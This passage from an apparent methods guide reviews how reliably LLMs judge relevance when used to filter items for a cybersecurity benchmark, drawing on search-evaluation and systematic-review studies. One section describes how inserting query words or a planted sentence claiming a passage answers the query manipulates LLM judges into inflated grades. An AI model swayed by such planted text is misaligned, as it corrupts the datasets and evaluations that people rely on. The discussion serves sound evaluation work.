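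Those counts are shares of all pairs, and most pairs are irrelevant, which gives a model far more chances to accept wrongly than to reject wrongly. The label counts that Farzi and Dietz list for the 2020 collection put the relevant share at 14.6%. This is enough to convert the published shares into sensitivity, specificity and precision. (The converted figures reproduce the kappas that Yu and colleagues report.)

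| Model, 2020 collection | Wrongly accepted, share of all pairs | Wrongly rejected, share of all pairs | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.8% | 1.7% | 0.16 | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.6% | 6.2% | 0.27 | 58% | 78% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.3% | 4.4% | 0.29 | 70% | 74% | 32% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 23.4% | 2.8% | 0.34 | 81% | 73% | 34% |

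Llama-3.2-3B was, if anything, too strict, since it missed 42% of the relevant passages and accepted only 22% of the irrelevant ones. It still wrongly accepted three times as many pairs as it wrongly rejected, because irrelevant passages outnumbered relevant ones almost six to one. Gemma-3-4B, by contrast, leans towards yes. If any of the four models had been used as a filter, about two-thirds or more of the items it kept would have been irrelevant.

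The same caution applies to the four-grade results, where the models overrated between 45% and 67% of the pairs in the 2020 collection. Human assessors had given 68% of the collection's pairs the lowest grade, and a model can only misjudge such a pair by rating it too high.

Most of the inflation was mild. The models often graded irrelevant passages as marginally or moderately relevant but rarely gave them the top grade. Yu and colleagues also had the models choose the better of two passages, showing each pair in both orders. The models chose the worse passage both times in only 4% to 10% of comparisons, but their choice changed with the order in 24% to 45%. They failed to distinguish the passages much more often than they consistently preferred the worse one, which also helps explain why system rankings hold up.

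Passage length also affected the grades. When Yu and colleagues shortened passages without changing their meaning, all four models tended to lower the grade, and longer versions raised the grades of passages that the models had first graded low. The models' confidence was about as high for wrong verdicts as for right ones.

*NormasTCU*, a collection of Brazilian legal documents, gives a cleaner test of overrating because several experts judged each pair. Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked four auditors from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts to grade 812 pairs as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2). In February 2026 the researchers gave the same pairs to DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and sabiazinho-4, a model specialised in Brazilian Portuguese, using two prompts with each model.

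The experts unanimously judged 360 of the pairs irrelevant. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a higher grade to 23% or 24% of these, depending on the prompt, gpt-5-mini to 47% or 49%, and sabiazinho-4 to 38% or 52%. A filter that admitted anything graded 1 or above would have let in about a quarter to a half of these documents. On the 66 pairs that the experts unanimously judged relevant, the models gave the same grade as the experts 71% to 86% of the time.

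Other models reject many relevant documents. Saha and colleagues tested models on whole Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted every relevant passage. GPT-4.1-mini rejected 28% to 39% of the relevant articles and GPT-4o-mini 36% to 43%. Llama-3.1-8B accepted at least 90% of the relevant articles, but also about 70% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked in the top 100. An article counted as relevant if any part of it was, and the models had trouble finding a short relevant passage in a long text. A filter could similarly miss a long exam question that raises a security problem in a single sentence.

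Their results also show that a model's specificity depends on how closely the irrelevant items resemble relevant ones. On the 2009 part of the collection, GPT-4.1-mini correctly rejected 78% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100, and 88% of those ranked between 700 and 800. A cybersecurity filter tested on history questions will therefore seem more accurate than it is on questions about programming and networks. Shared vocabulary may explain only part of this effect. Earlier evidence linked false positives to words that the passage shared with the query, but Saha and colleagues found only a weak correlation between such overlap and Llama-3.1-8B's estimate that an irrelevant article was relevant (0.26 and 0.28 in the two parts of the collection).

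The same model can err in different directions on different collections. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns structured decisions instead of text. On NormasTCU, it gave a grade above irrelevant to 45% of the pairs that were irrelevant according to the experts' averaged grades. On a collection of legislative proposals, it graded 20% of pairs too low and 15% too high.

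### Models agree with one another more than with experts

Fernandes and colleagues compared every pair of judges on NormasTCU, using a form of kappa that penalises large differences in grade more heavily. Its values are not comparable with the kappas above. Pairs of experts scored between 0.55 and 0.73. Every pair of model judges agreed more (0.63 to 0.91) than any model did with any expert (0.32 to 0.53), though some of the highest values come from one model with two different prompts.

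A second model is therefore a weak check on a filter. If both models tend to call loosely related documents relevant, they will often agree on those documents and both be wrong. A vote among several models would remove errors that only one of them makes, but not the errors they share.

The Jev results fit this pattern but cannot prove it. Fernandes and Pereira tested Jev on four collections and report the same form of kappa. Kappa was 0.52 on NormasTCU, where up to four experts judged each pair, and 0.65 on the legislative collection, where one expert did. It was 0.68 and 0.82 on the other two collections, whose reference labels came from a language model. The collections also differ in subject, document length and grading scale, so the source of the labels may not be the only reason kappa varies.

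A human had reviewed the labels behind the 0.82, but that review is weak evidence that the labels are correct. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the expert agreed entirely with the model's scores, and the collection's creators warned that people who check existing labels tend to accept them unless they are plainly wrong. Reference labels are much stronger evidence if the people who write them have not seen the model's verdicts.

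### Screening studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review starts with a deliberately broad database search. Researchers then screen the titles and abstracts against the review's written criteria and read the full text of the studies that pass. An LLM filter can do the title and abstract screening.

In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) tested abstract screening with six language models on 23 reviews from the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of medical reviews. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. The researchers repeated each review's original database search and gave the models the title and abstract of each record along with the review's criteria.

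They first built a test set of 800 records, made up of every study the reviews had included and 23 randomly chosen rejects from each review. The best precision on this set was 92.7%. They then ran the best combinations of model and prompt on all 119,695 search results, where sensitivity ranged from 75.6% to 100% but precision ranged from 0.4% to 9.6%.

Both sets contain the same eligible studies, but the small one has about 529 ineligible records and the large one about 119,400, or 226 times as many. Even if its error rates stayed the same, a filter with a precision of 92.7% on the small set would have a precision of 5.3% on the large one. This real trial shows the effect of prevalence that the previous section calculated for invented pools.

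The trial also compared the models with three researchers who screened the same 800 records. The best model result beat the best human on sensitivity (100% against 77.5%), precision (92.7% against 91.1%) and balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (90.4% against 86.5%). The comparison favours the models in two ways. In a 2024 preprint of the trial, Sanghera and colleagues explain that they chose each model's prompt on the same 800 records, so the models' scores partly reflect that selection. The best scores also came from different models. GPT-3.5, for example, missed no relevant records when its prompt pushed heavily towards inclusion, but such a prompt also admits more irrelevant records.

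The design puts the models at a disadvantage because the reference labels are based on which studies the reviews included after someone had read the full texts. An abstract can look eligible when the full study is not, so a model that correctly sent such a record on for full reading got a false positive. The original Cochrane reviewers also had very low precision by this standard.

Cao, Sang and colleagues (2025) obtained more even results with GPT-4-0125-preview, a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. They developed prompt templates on part of a set of 48,425 citations from ten reviews and tested them on the rest. In abstract screening, average sensitivity was 97.7% and average specificity 85.2%. These results are good for a review but would not be for a benchmark, because the same rates give a precision of 26% in a pool where 5% of the items are relevant, and 6% where 1% are.

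Reviewers write prompts that favour inclusion. They can tolerate low precision because people read the full text of everything that passes. If a team publishes what its filter keeps without a second reading, the irrelevant items stay in, so it should not copy a screening prompt or threshold solely for its high sensitivity.

Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on five reviews. They refined the prompts to miss as few eligible studies as possible, and told the models to exclude a study only when its abstract plainly contradicted a criterion. One of the reviews, on hernia prevention, is reported in enough detail to calculate precision, and 18 of its 3,937 records were eligible. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly kept 99 records, a specificity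 of 97.5%, and about 15% of the records it kept were eligible. Qwen 2.5 wrongly kept 16, and half of the records it kept were eligible.

Qwen 2.5, the stricter model, also missed more eligible studies. Across the five reviews, it found between 77% and 89% of them at the abstract stage, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 found between 90% and 100%. Its lowest result came from a review of statins, where it found 23 of 30, even though the prompt leaned towards inclusion. With so few eligible studies the percentages are rough, since each missed study in that review lowers the result by more than three points.

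Of these studies, the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to domain filtering. The reviewers had two models judge 1,888 records on three subject-matter criteria: whether the study used AI or data science, whether it was set in an emergency department, and whether it dealt with operational outcomes such as crowding or waiting times. They checked the verdicts against human labels for 150 records, 80 of them relevant. LLaMA 3.3 found 54 of the 80 (67.5%) and LLaMA 4 Scout found 64 (80%), both with a precision close to 89%.

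That precision probably does not hold for the whole pool. Wang and colleagues describe the 150 records as a random sample, and 53% of them were relevant. But after humans settled the conflicts between the two models, only 390 of the 1,888 records (21%) went on to full reading. If the sample was representative, the pool held about 1,000 relevant records and the screening wrongly excluded more than 600 of them. If the sample was unrepresentative and the true share is nearer 21%, LLaMA 4 Scout's error rates imply a precision of about 65%.

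Of the 390 studies that passed, the reviewers rejected 212 after reading the full texts because they did not meet one of the three criteria. The models may have misjudged some of these, and other abstracts may not have contained enough information to decide. Benchmark builders who filter on a title, a category or the first few lines of a document are also limited by missing information, and a better model would not solve that.

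### What the human labels can settle

Human reviewers also miss relevant studies. Sanghera and colleagues cite a test in which single reviewers found 87% of them and pairs of reviewers found 97%. If a model finds a relevant study that a lone reviewer overlooked, it counts as a false positive in the comparison. The original Cochrane authors automatically have a sensitivity of 100%, because their own decisions define which studies are eligible.

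Careful experts can also disagree. On NormasTCU, the experts agreed unanimously on 54% of the pairs, and on 18% at least one chose "irrelevant" while another chose "relevant". Fernandes and colleagues trace some of this to the queries. One query is just "rules of procedure", but the court and its training institute each have their own rules, and later acts have amended both. One expert might accept all of these documents, another might give full marks only to the rules themselves, and a third might reject everything about the institute, so no filter's verdicts could match all three. As with the hospital question, the remedy is a more exact definition.

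In the LLMJudge contest, one team thought that GPT-4o's grades made more sense than the human ones. It trained one classifier on GPT-4o's labels and an otherwise identical one on the human labels. The classifiers' kappas against the human test labels were almost the same, 0.206 and 0.211. This result cannot show whether the team was right about the grades, because both classifiers were tested only against the human labels it doubted.

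A model may also agree closely with human judges because it saw their judgments in training. The Cochrane reviews date from 2023, and several of the models that Sanghera and colleagues tested came out in 2024, so those models may have been trained on the reviews and their lists of eligible studies. Farzi and Dietz made the 2023 search collection their main test for this reason. GPT-4o's yes-or-no kappa was 0.50 on the 2019 collection, 0.45 on the 2020 one and 0.42 on the 2023 one. We would expect this decline if older labels had leaked into its training data, but the collections differ in other ways, and LLaMA-3.3-70B did better on the 2023 collection than on the 2020 one. Results on old public collections may therefore overstate how well a model will agree with human judges on new material.

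Results for one domain definition also don't carry over reliably to another. Sanghera and colleagues found that the same models and prompts performed very differently across reviews, and they recommend testing the filter on each new subject before relying on it. Human and model performance were loosely correlated across reviews, which they suspect is because some reviews state their criteria more clearly than others. If so, a vague definition of cybersecurity would make both the human reference labels and the model's verdicts less accurate.

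### The dispute over replacing human judges

Search researchers disagree about whether models can replace human assessors. The case for replacement relies mainly on rankings of search systems. Fernandes and Pereira summarise work by Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft, who found that models labelled documents about as well as the trained assessors of TREC, a search evaluation conference, and much better than crowd workers. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that rankings based on GPT-4o's labels closely matched those based on human labels at TREC 2024, and that adding people brought little benefit. The match was weaker for individual topics.

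Defenders can also argue that a single human assessor is an unreliable standard. On NormasTCU, Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems by each judge's grades and compared each ranking with one based on the experts' averaged grades. With nDCG@10, which rewards systems for placing the best documents near the top, the models' rankings had a tau between 0.81 and 0.92. Two of the four experts' rankings had a tau of only 0.54, even though their own grades were part of the average. However, those two experts had left 87 and 99 pairs unjudged, so differences in judgment don't fully explain the gap.

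The models did less well on two simpler measures, the share of the top ten results that are relevant and the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top ten, with tau between 0.77 and 0.87. Fernandes and colleagues advise against using model labels with either measure. Both count relevant documents without regard to their order, as precision and sensitivity do for a filter, but both are also unstable in a collection of 46 queries.

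Opponents of model judges accept that average rankings often match those from human judges, but they worry about what happens once model judges become the standard. For *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), Clarke and Dietz built a search entry by copying the organisers' procedure for choosing documents and labelling them with a model. Rahmani and colleagues report that this entry consistently scored higher with the model's labels than with human ones. Developers who tune their systems against a model judge could unintentionally inflate their scores in the same way. Sakai and colleagues, whom Saha and colleagues cite, argue that models miss fine differences in relevance that people notice. Saha and colleagues conclude from their own tests that models can greatly reduce the human work but cannot replace human assessors.

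The two sides are partly arguing about different uses. The evidence for replacing human judges comes mostly from ranking a varied group of existing systems, while the strongest objections concern systems that are close in quality or that developers built with the judge in mind.

Neither argument transfers directly to a dataset filter. Nobody writes exam questions to get them through a cybersecurity filter, so the risk of gaming is small. It is larger for web pages, whose authors may want to attract attention, and for questions generated by another model. A filter also doesn't benefit from averaging, so a high tau is no reason to trust its individual verdicts. The direct evidence is agreement on single items, which in these studies is too low to skip human checking.

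The most recent general-purpose models in these studies are gpt-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which Fernandes and colleagues tested in February 2026, and better ones have appeared since. A stronger model may well make fewer clear mistakes, such as accepting documents that every expert rejects, but it will still disagree with some experts whenever they disagree with each other.

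## How wording, format and order change the verdict

A measured sensitivity or specificity applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. The same model may judge the same item differently if a team rewords the instruction, asks for a rating instead of a yes or no, or puts more items into each request. Researchers measure this by keeping the item and the criterion fixed and changing only how they ask. If the verdict changes, one of the two answers must be wrong, and the team can detect this without human labels.

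### How much the prompt says about the criteria

*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) tested 515 prompts for screening medical papers. The prompts differed in length, in which part of a paper the model was instructed to look at, and in how much information they included about the review: none, only that the papers were for a systematic review, its title, or its full selection criteria. The study ran every prompt with three models from 2024 (Llama 3 with 8 and with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large) on the search results of four reviews, once with only titles and once with abstracts, for a total of 12,360 runs.

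On average, the models kept 83.6% of the eligible papers (sensitivity) and rejected only 36.6% of the others (specificity), with standard deviations of 17 and 24 points. Some of that spread comes from differences among the models and reviews, so averaging each prompt over all its runs shows the effect of wording more clearly. The prompt with the highest sensitivity told the model that it was a world-class clinical researcher and specified the reply format, but did not say what to select. It kept 98.8% of the eligible papers and rejected only 8.7% of the others.

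The prompts with the best F1 all contained the selection criteria, and the top one reached a sensitivity of 72.2% and a specificity of 66.1%, which gives a Youden's J of 0.38. The prompt without criteria had a J of 0.08, so it barely separated eligible papers from ineligible ones. In a pool where 5% of the items belong, it would keep 92% of the pool, compared with 36% for the top prompt.

Across all runs, adding the criteria raised F1 by 8.1 points but lowered sensitivity by 4.7. A fuller definition of cybersecurity would probably affect a benchmark filter the same way, admitting fewer irrelevant questions but losing a few more relevant ones. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports a similar shift in search evaluation. Four models agreed with one another least when they saw only the query. Adding a written description of what the searcher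 wanted raised their agreement and lowered the share of documents they judged relevant, although that share stayed above the human assessors'.

A prompt's wording can change the verdict even when the criteria stay the same. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on the same passages and the same 0-to-3 scale, using three prompts. GPT-4 called 31% of the passages relevant when the prompt asked for an explanation before the grade, and 57% when it told the model to imagine using the passage in a report. Human assessors called 33% relevant. Claude 3 Opus ranged from 50% to 71% across the three prompts, while GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model in the test, ranged only from 32% to 41%.

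Worked examples in the prompt can also change the result. Saha and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini six examples and had it copy out the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles. With very short example documents, it found 72% of the text that human assessors had highlighted, and 62% of what it copied was relevant. With longer examples, those figures were 81% and 58%. This task was harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, but examples in a filter prompt could shift the verdicts in the same way.

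### Asking for a rating or for a yes

A team can ask the model "Is this question about cybersecurity?" or ask it for a rating from 0 to 10 and keep everything above 5. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared these two formats on subjects other than relevance, using Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

In one experiment, the models judged 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." Each prompt described a person from a US social survey and told the model to answer as that person. The model then either rated its support from 0 to 10 or answered yes or no. Lu and colleagues counted a rating above the midpoint as support and assigned ratings at the midpoint at random. The other experiment used the same method on 213 news headlines, which eight people had already rated and the models judged as positive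 or negative.

| What the model answered with | Share judged favourably |
|---|---|
| **Value statements** (share supported) | |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| Yes = support, no = oppose | 60.7% |
| 1 = support, 0 = oppose | 65.7% |
| 0 = support, 1 = oppose | 58.7% |
| **Headlines** (share called positive) | |
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| The letters K and L, with their meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
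| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

Support fell by almost 14 points when the models answered yes or no instead of giving a rating, even though the statements and the imagined people were the same. The word "no" does not explain the drop, because support also fell when the models answered with digits. For headlines, answering with the neutral letters K and L lowered the share of positive answers about as much as answering yes or no did.

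The models also tended to answer "no" whether Lu and colleagues asked if a headline was positive or if it was negative (last two rows of the table). Asking if it was negative, so that "no" meant positive, raised the share of headlines judged positive to 59.3%, 36 points higher than asking if it was positive. The size of this effect varied a good deal between models.

Ratings and yes-or-no answers could differ simply because people and models require more than a 5 out of 10 before they say yes. The value statements can't rule this out because they have no correct answers. The headlines are better evidence. Compared with the human ratings, the models' ratings showed no significant overall lean, while their two-way answers leaned towards "negative".

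This is only indirect evidence about relevance filters, because the models were imitating survey respondents. An opinion on abortion depends on who is answering, whereas a relevance verdict should not. Still, the study shows that a team can't assume error rates measured with ratings will hold when the filter gives yes-or-no answers.

### A lean towards one answer

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, which is called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether language models do the same, using 37,975 question variations built from nine sets of mostly legal texts. Each text had two possible labels, and the neutral wording offered both, for example by asking whether a contract clause was valid or void. The other wordings asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid (also phrased as "don't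 you agree"), and whether the model disagreed.

In English, all five models chose the first label less often when the question named only that label. GPT-4o chose it for 63% of the texts with the neutral wording, but said yes to only 37% when asked about it alone. Across the models, answers against the first label rose by 31% to 203%. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means. The counts for the "disagree" question do not fit this conclusion well. In that question, "no" means that the clause is valid, so a consistent GPT-4o would have said "no" 2,129 times, as often as it chose the first label in the neutral wording. It said "no" 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than they chose the first label in the neutral wording. In every yes-or-no wording, then, the models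 endorsed the named label less often than when they chose between two labels.

A bias against the label named in the question fits both these counts and the main results better. Part of the gap may instead come from the order of the options, because the neutral wording always listed the same label first and some models may favour the first option.

If the pattern carries over to relevance, the prompt "Is this question about cybersecurity?" will admit fewer items than one that offers the choices "Cybersecurity" and "Other", as *Primus* did. Whether that helps depends on which errors the filter already makes. On one contract task, Mistral Small wrongly accepted 48% of cases with the neutral wording, and a push towards "no" raised its accuracy. On another, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly accepted only 2%, and the same push lowered its accuracy.

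Other models lean the other way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short logic problems, asking each question together with its negation. For example, a prompt might state that Savir is probably going to be at a party and ask "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The right answer is yes, but it becomes no if the question begins "Is it false that" instead. A model with a strong lean toward one answer gives it to both questions and gets one of them wrong.

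Hasan and colleagues measure a model's lean toward "yes" as its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. They also report the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the floor. A model that always answers "yes" has a floor of 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct | Lean |
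|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 64% | 10 points to yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 82% | 25 points to no |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46% | 80% | 34 points to no |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 87% | 20 points to no |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 29% | 89% | 60 points to no |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 94% | 10% | 84 points to yes |

Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B answered 54.8% of all questions correctly by saying yes almost every time. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the figures describe direct answers. Models that reason first may favor one answer less, but many filters ask for a one-word verdict to save money.

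A team can adapt this test to its own filter without any reference labels. It asks the model whether a question concerns cybersecurity and, in a separate request, whether it is false that the question concerns cybersecurity. Two answers of "yes" or two answers of "no" contradict each other. If most contradictions are double yeses, the model leans towards "yes", and the filter probably admits too much. (Asking whether the question belongs to some other subject would not work, because the hospital question belongs to both law and security.)

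The negation needs careful wording. Hasan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% of questions correctly when the negation used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, and Sonnet 4.6 said yes to 84.5% of such questions. The test also can't detect consistent mistakes. If a model never counts data protection as security, it will reject the hospital question in both wordings without contradicting itself.

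### Items judged in the same request

Teams often put many items into one prompt to save money, since the model then reads the definition only once per batch. The verdict on an item may depend on the others in its batch. Human assessors have the same problem, which psychologists call threshold priming. They grade a middling document more generously after a run of poor ones.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested four older models: GPT-3.5, two Llama 2 models and one that the paper calls GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4o in others. For each of ten search queries, they took passages that human assessors had graded 2 on a 0-to-3 relevance scale and placed either highly relevant passages (grade 3) or irrelevant ones (grade 0) before them. The model then graded the whole batch. They repeated this 20 times per query.

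For a query about the life cycle of a flea, the GPT-4 model gave the same grade-2 passages an average of 0.88 after four highly relevant passages and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. It gave significantly higher grades after irrelevant passages on nine of the ten queries. Llama 2 70B showed the same effect with short batches, but a slight reverse effect with the longest ones.

In a pool where few questions concern cybersecurity, most batches would contain mainly irrelevant items, so a borderline question would tend to get a higher grade. The same question would tend to get a lower grade if the file were sorted by topic and the question followed twenty others about encryption. The order of the file would then affect which questions end up in the benchmark.

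Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce priming by telling the model to adopt a personality. They tested this on 49 queries with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models. An agreeable personality reduced priming in all eight set-ups for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. They did not check whether it made the grades more accurate.

Batch size also affected newer models. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, screened 1,131 records for a review of how people interpret each other's gaze. In March 2026 they gave the records to GPT-5.4 through the ChatGPT website, once in files of about 100 and once all together. The model kept 82.6% of the records that later proved eligible when it received separate files, and 66.8% when it received a single file. Gemini 3's share fell from 77.2% to 66.1%.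 Smaller batches did not always help. GPT-5.4 kept 79.7% when it worked through the records ten at a time, slightly less than with files of about 100.

Figalová and colleagues warn that they did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of batch size. It also favours the separate files, because they read the full text only of records that at least one of four chosen screenings had kept, and two of those four were the separate-file runs of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. The count would therefore miss any eligible record that only the single-file runs kept.

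The order of items still affects recent models when they compare two texts. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 choose the better of two research ideas, with each pair shown in both orders. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its choice in at least 89.0% of comparisons and Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%. On significance and clarity, Opus 4.8 kept its choice in only 72.3% to 76.0%. A filter that judges one item per request avoids this problem but costs more.

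### Misleading words and shortened texts

Changing a text without changing its relevance shows what a model responds to in it. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* tested GPT-4 on 100-word passages made of words drawn at random from a collection of American English, with the search query inserted at a random point. The passages were nonsense and all deserved a 0, but with the simplest prompt GPT-4 gave about 26% of them the top grade. It made fewer such errors with the two longer prompts.

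The researchers also inserted queries into real passages that both the human assessors and the model had judged irrelevant. These passages misled the models more often, though GPT-4 usually raised the grade only to 1. Real pools contain sensible texts rather than random words, so a filter is far more likely to make this milder error. A cutoff at grade 2 would exclude most of these passages, but a filter that accepts grade 1 would let them in.

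Some prompts that agreed well with human assessors still failed these tests. The simplest prompt, for example, had a good kappa but was much more vulnerable to inserted queries. Across all 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between kappa and the size of the error was −0.68, so kappa only partly predicted the error. GPT-4o resisted inserted queries best, especially in random text. The crudest version of this failure has probably become rarer since 2024.

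In another test, the researchers added a sentence claiming that the passage was devoted to the query and contained the exact answer, and placed it before irrelevant text. Among the large models, this affected only Command-R+ when the text was random words, but it led some to give higher grades when the text was a real passage. A pool of cybersecurity documents is especially vulnerable to this, because some of them discuss such hidden instructions and quote them in full.

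Teams may also shorten long documents before judging them. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts on full texts with verdicts on 80- and 120-token summaries written by GPT-4o, using three search collections. With summaries, GPT-4o gave slightly more texts a 0 (for example, 60.6% instead of 56.7% on the 2020 collection), and its agreement with human assessors hardly changed.

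Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts changed much more. On the same collection, it rated 54.0% of the full texts 0, compared with 30.0% of the 80-token summaries and 62.7% of the 120-token summaries. Its yes-or-no kappa fell from 0.33 on the full texts to 0.22 on the 80-token summaries. The 2019 and 2020 collections contain only passages, so the summaries had little to leave out. A summary of a long document could easily drop the one sentence that makes the document relevant.

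### Running the same prompt twice

A model's verdicts can change even when the files and instructions stay the same. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice on the same files with the same instructions. Each run kept about 83% of the eligible records, and the two runs gave the same verdict on 91.7% of all records. They differed on the other 94, of which 29 were eligible, so datasets built from the two runs would have differed by 94 records despite almost identical overall figures.

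More than 94 records had unstable verdicts. If a model keeps a record with probability r each time, two runs disagree on it with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most one half. To produce 94 disagreements, at least about 190 records (a sixth of the pool) must have had verdicts that could change between runs. The lead researcher and a team of trained students agreed on 72.8% of the records, so the model was more consistent with itself than the two human screenings were with each other.

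These runs used the website's default settings. Researchers who use a programming interface often set the temperature to zero so that the model always chooses its most probable next word, but verdicts can still vary. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as a judge at temperature zero with a fixed random seed and still got different verdicts between runs. OpenAI does not guarantee repeatable outputs even with those settings.

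Consistency also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured it over three runs of each judge with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Qwen 3's alpha was close to 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement, on one set of summaries. On a benchmark of chatbot answers it was 0.56, and the model gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Verdicts were much steadier in *SLR-Eval* (2026), where models checked software designs against specific criteria. All nine judgments of a criterion agreed in 85.8% of 39,698 cases. Judging relevance to a clearly defined subject is probably closer to checking a specific criterion than to rating general quality.

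A common remedy is to run the filter several times and take a majority vote. This makes the model's usual verdict on an item more likely to win, so it helps only if that verdict is correct. If the model gives the right verdict 70% of the time, a vote of three runs is right 78% of the time and a vote of nine runs 90%. But if the model gives the right verdict only 30% of the time, a vote of nine runs is right 10% of the time.

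Each of the repeated GPT-5.4 runs missed about 55 of the 316 eligible records. The published counts imply that a second run recovered about a quarter of these and that both runs missed about 40, so most of the misses appear to be consistent rather than random. Keeping every record that either run kept would raise sensitivity from about 83% to 87%, but would also admit more irrelevant records. More runs might recover a few more eligible records, but not those the model rejects every time.

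Taking the majority of nine judgments brought a similarly small gain in *SLR-Eval*. A single judgment agreed with one human reviewer on 91.3% of criteria and with the other on 88.5%, and the majority of nine raised these figures to 92.4% and 89.7%. The two reviewers agreed with each other on only 89.6%, so some of the remaining disagreement must come from the humans.

A team needs reference labels to detect systematic bias, because a model that always makes the same mistake looks perfectly consistent. The labels also have to be reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 generated responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. Human inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain why a model's ratings differ from theirs.

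Combining different models or wordings can remove some consistent biases. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards "no" in the logic test and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards "yes", so their errors would partly cancel out. Asking both a question and its negation can also offset a bias towards one word. Combining doesn't remove biases that all the models share, so a panel whose members all lean towards "yes" will approve almost everything.

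## Whether the confidence score means what it says

A team could tolerate an unreliable filter if it knew which verdicts to doubt. It could accept the verdicts the model is sure about and have people check only the doubtful ones, as a later section describes. This works only if wrong verdicts receive lower scores than right ones. To use a fixed cutoff such as 0.8, the team also needs the scores themselves to be accurate. A score can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

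### Three ways to get a score

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction to every multiple-choice question that asks for the probability that the answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty and 25 a random guess among four options. A filter prompt can include a similar instruction. The number is then the model's confidence in its verdict, so a team has to convert it before ranking items by relevance. A "yes" at 90% becomes a relevance score of 0.9, and a "no" at 90% becomes 0.1.

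A filter can use the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as a confidence score, without asking the model to state one. Ask-LLM, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 for choosing training text, does this. Its prompt contains a passage and the question of whether it is informative enough to train a language model on, with "yes" and "no" as the options. The score is the probability of "yes" as the next token, and the method keeps the highest-scoring passages.

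Suppose that after the hospital question the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.56, "no" 0.24, and other openings such as "This" the remaining 0.20. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" gives a score of 0.56/0.80 = 0.70, so the probability given to other openings doesn't lower the score.

The team can also run the same prompt several times, with some randomness switched on, and use the share of runs that say yes as the score. Seven yeses in ten runs give a score of 0.7. This works with any provider, since it needs only the verdicts, but ten runs cost ten times as much as one and the result is still imprecise. If the model would say yes 70% of the time in the long run, the share from ten runs has a standard error of about 0.14.

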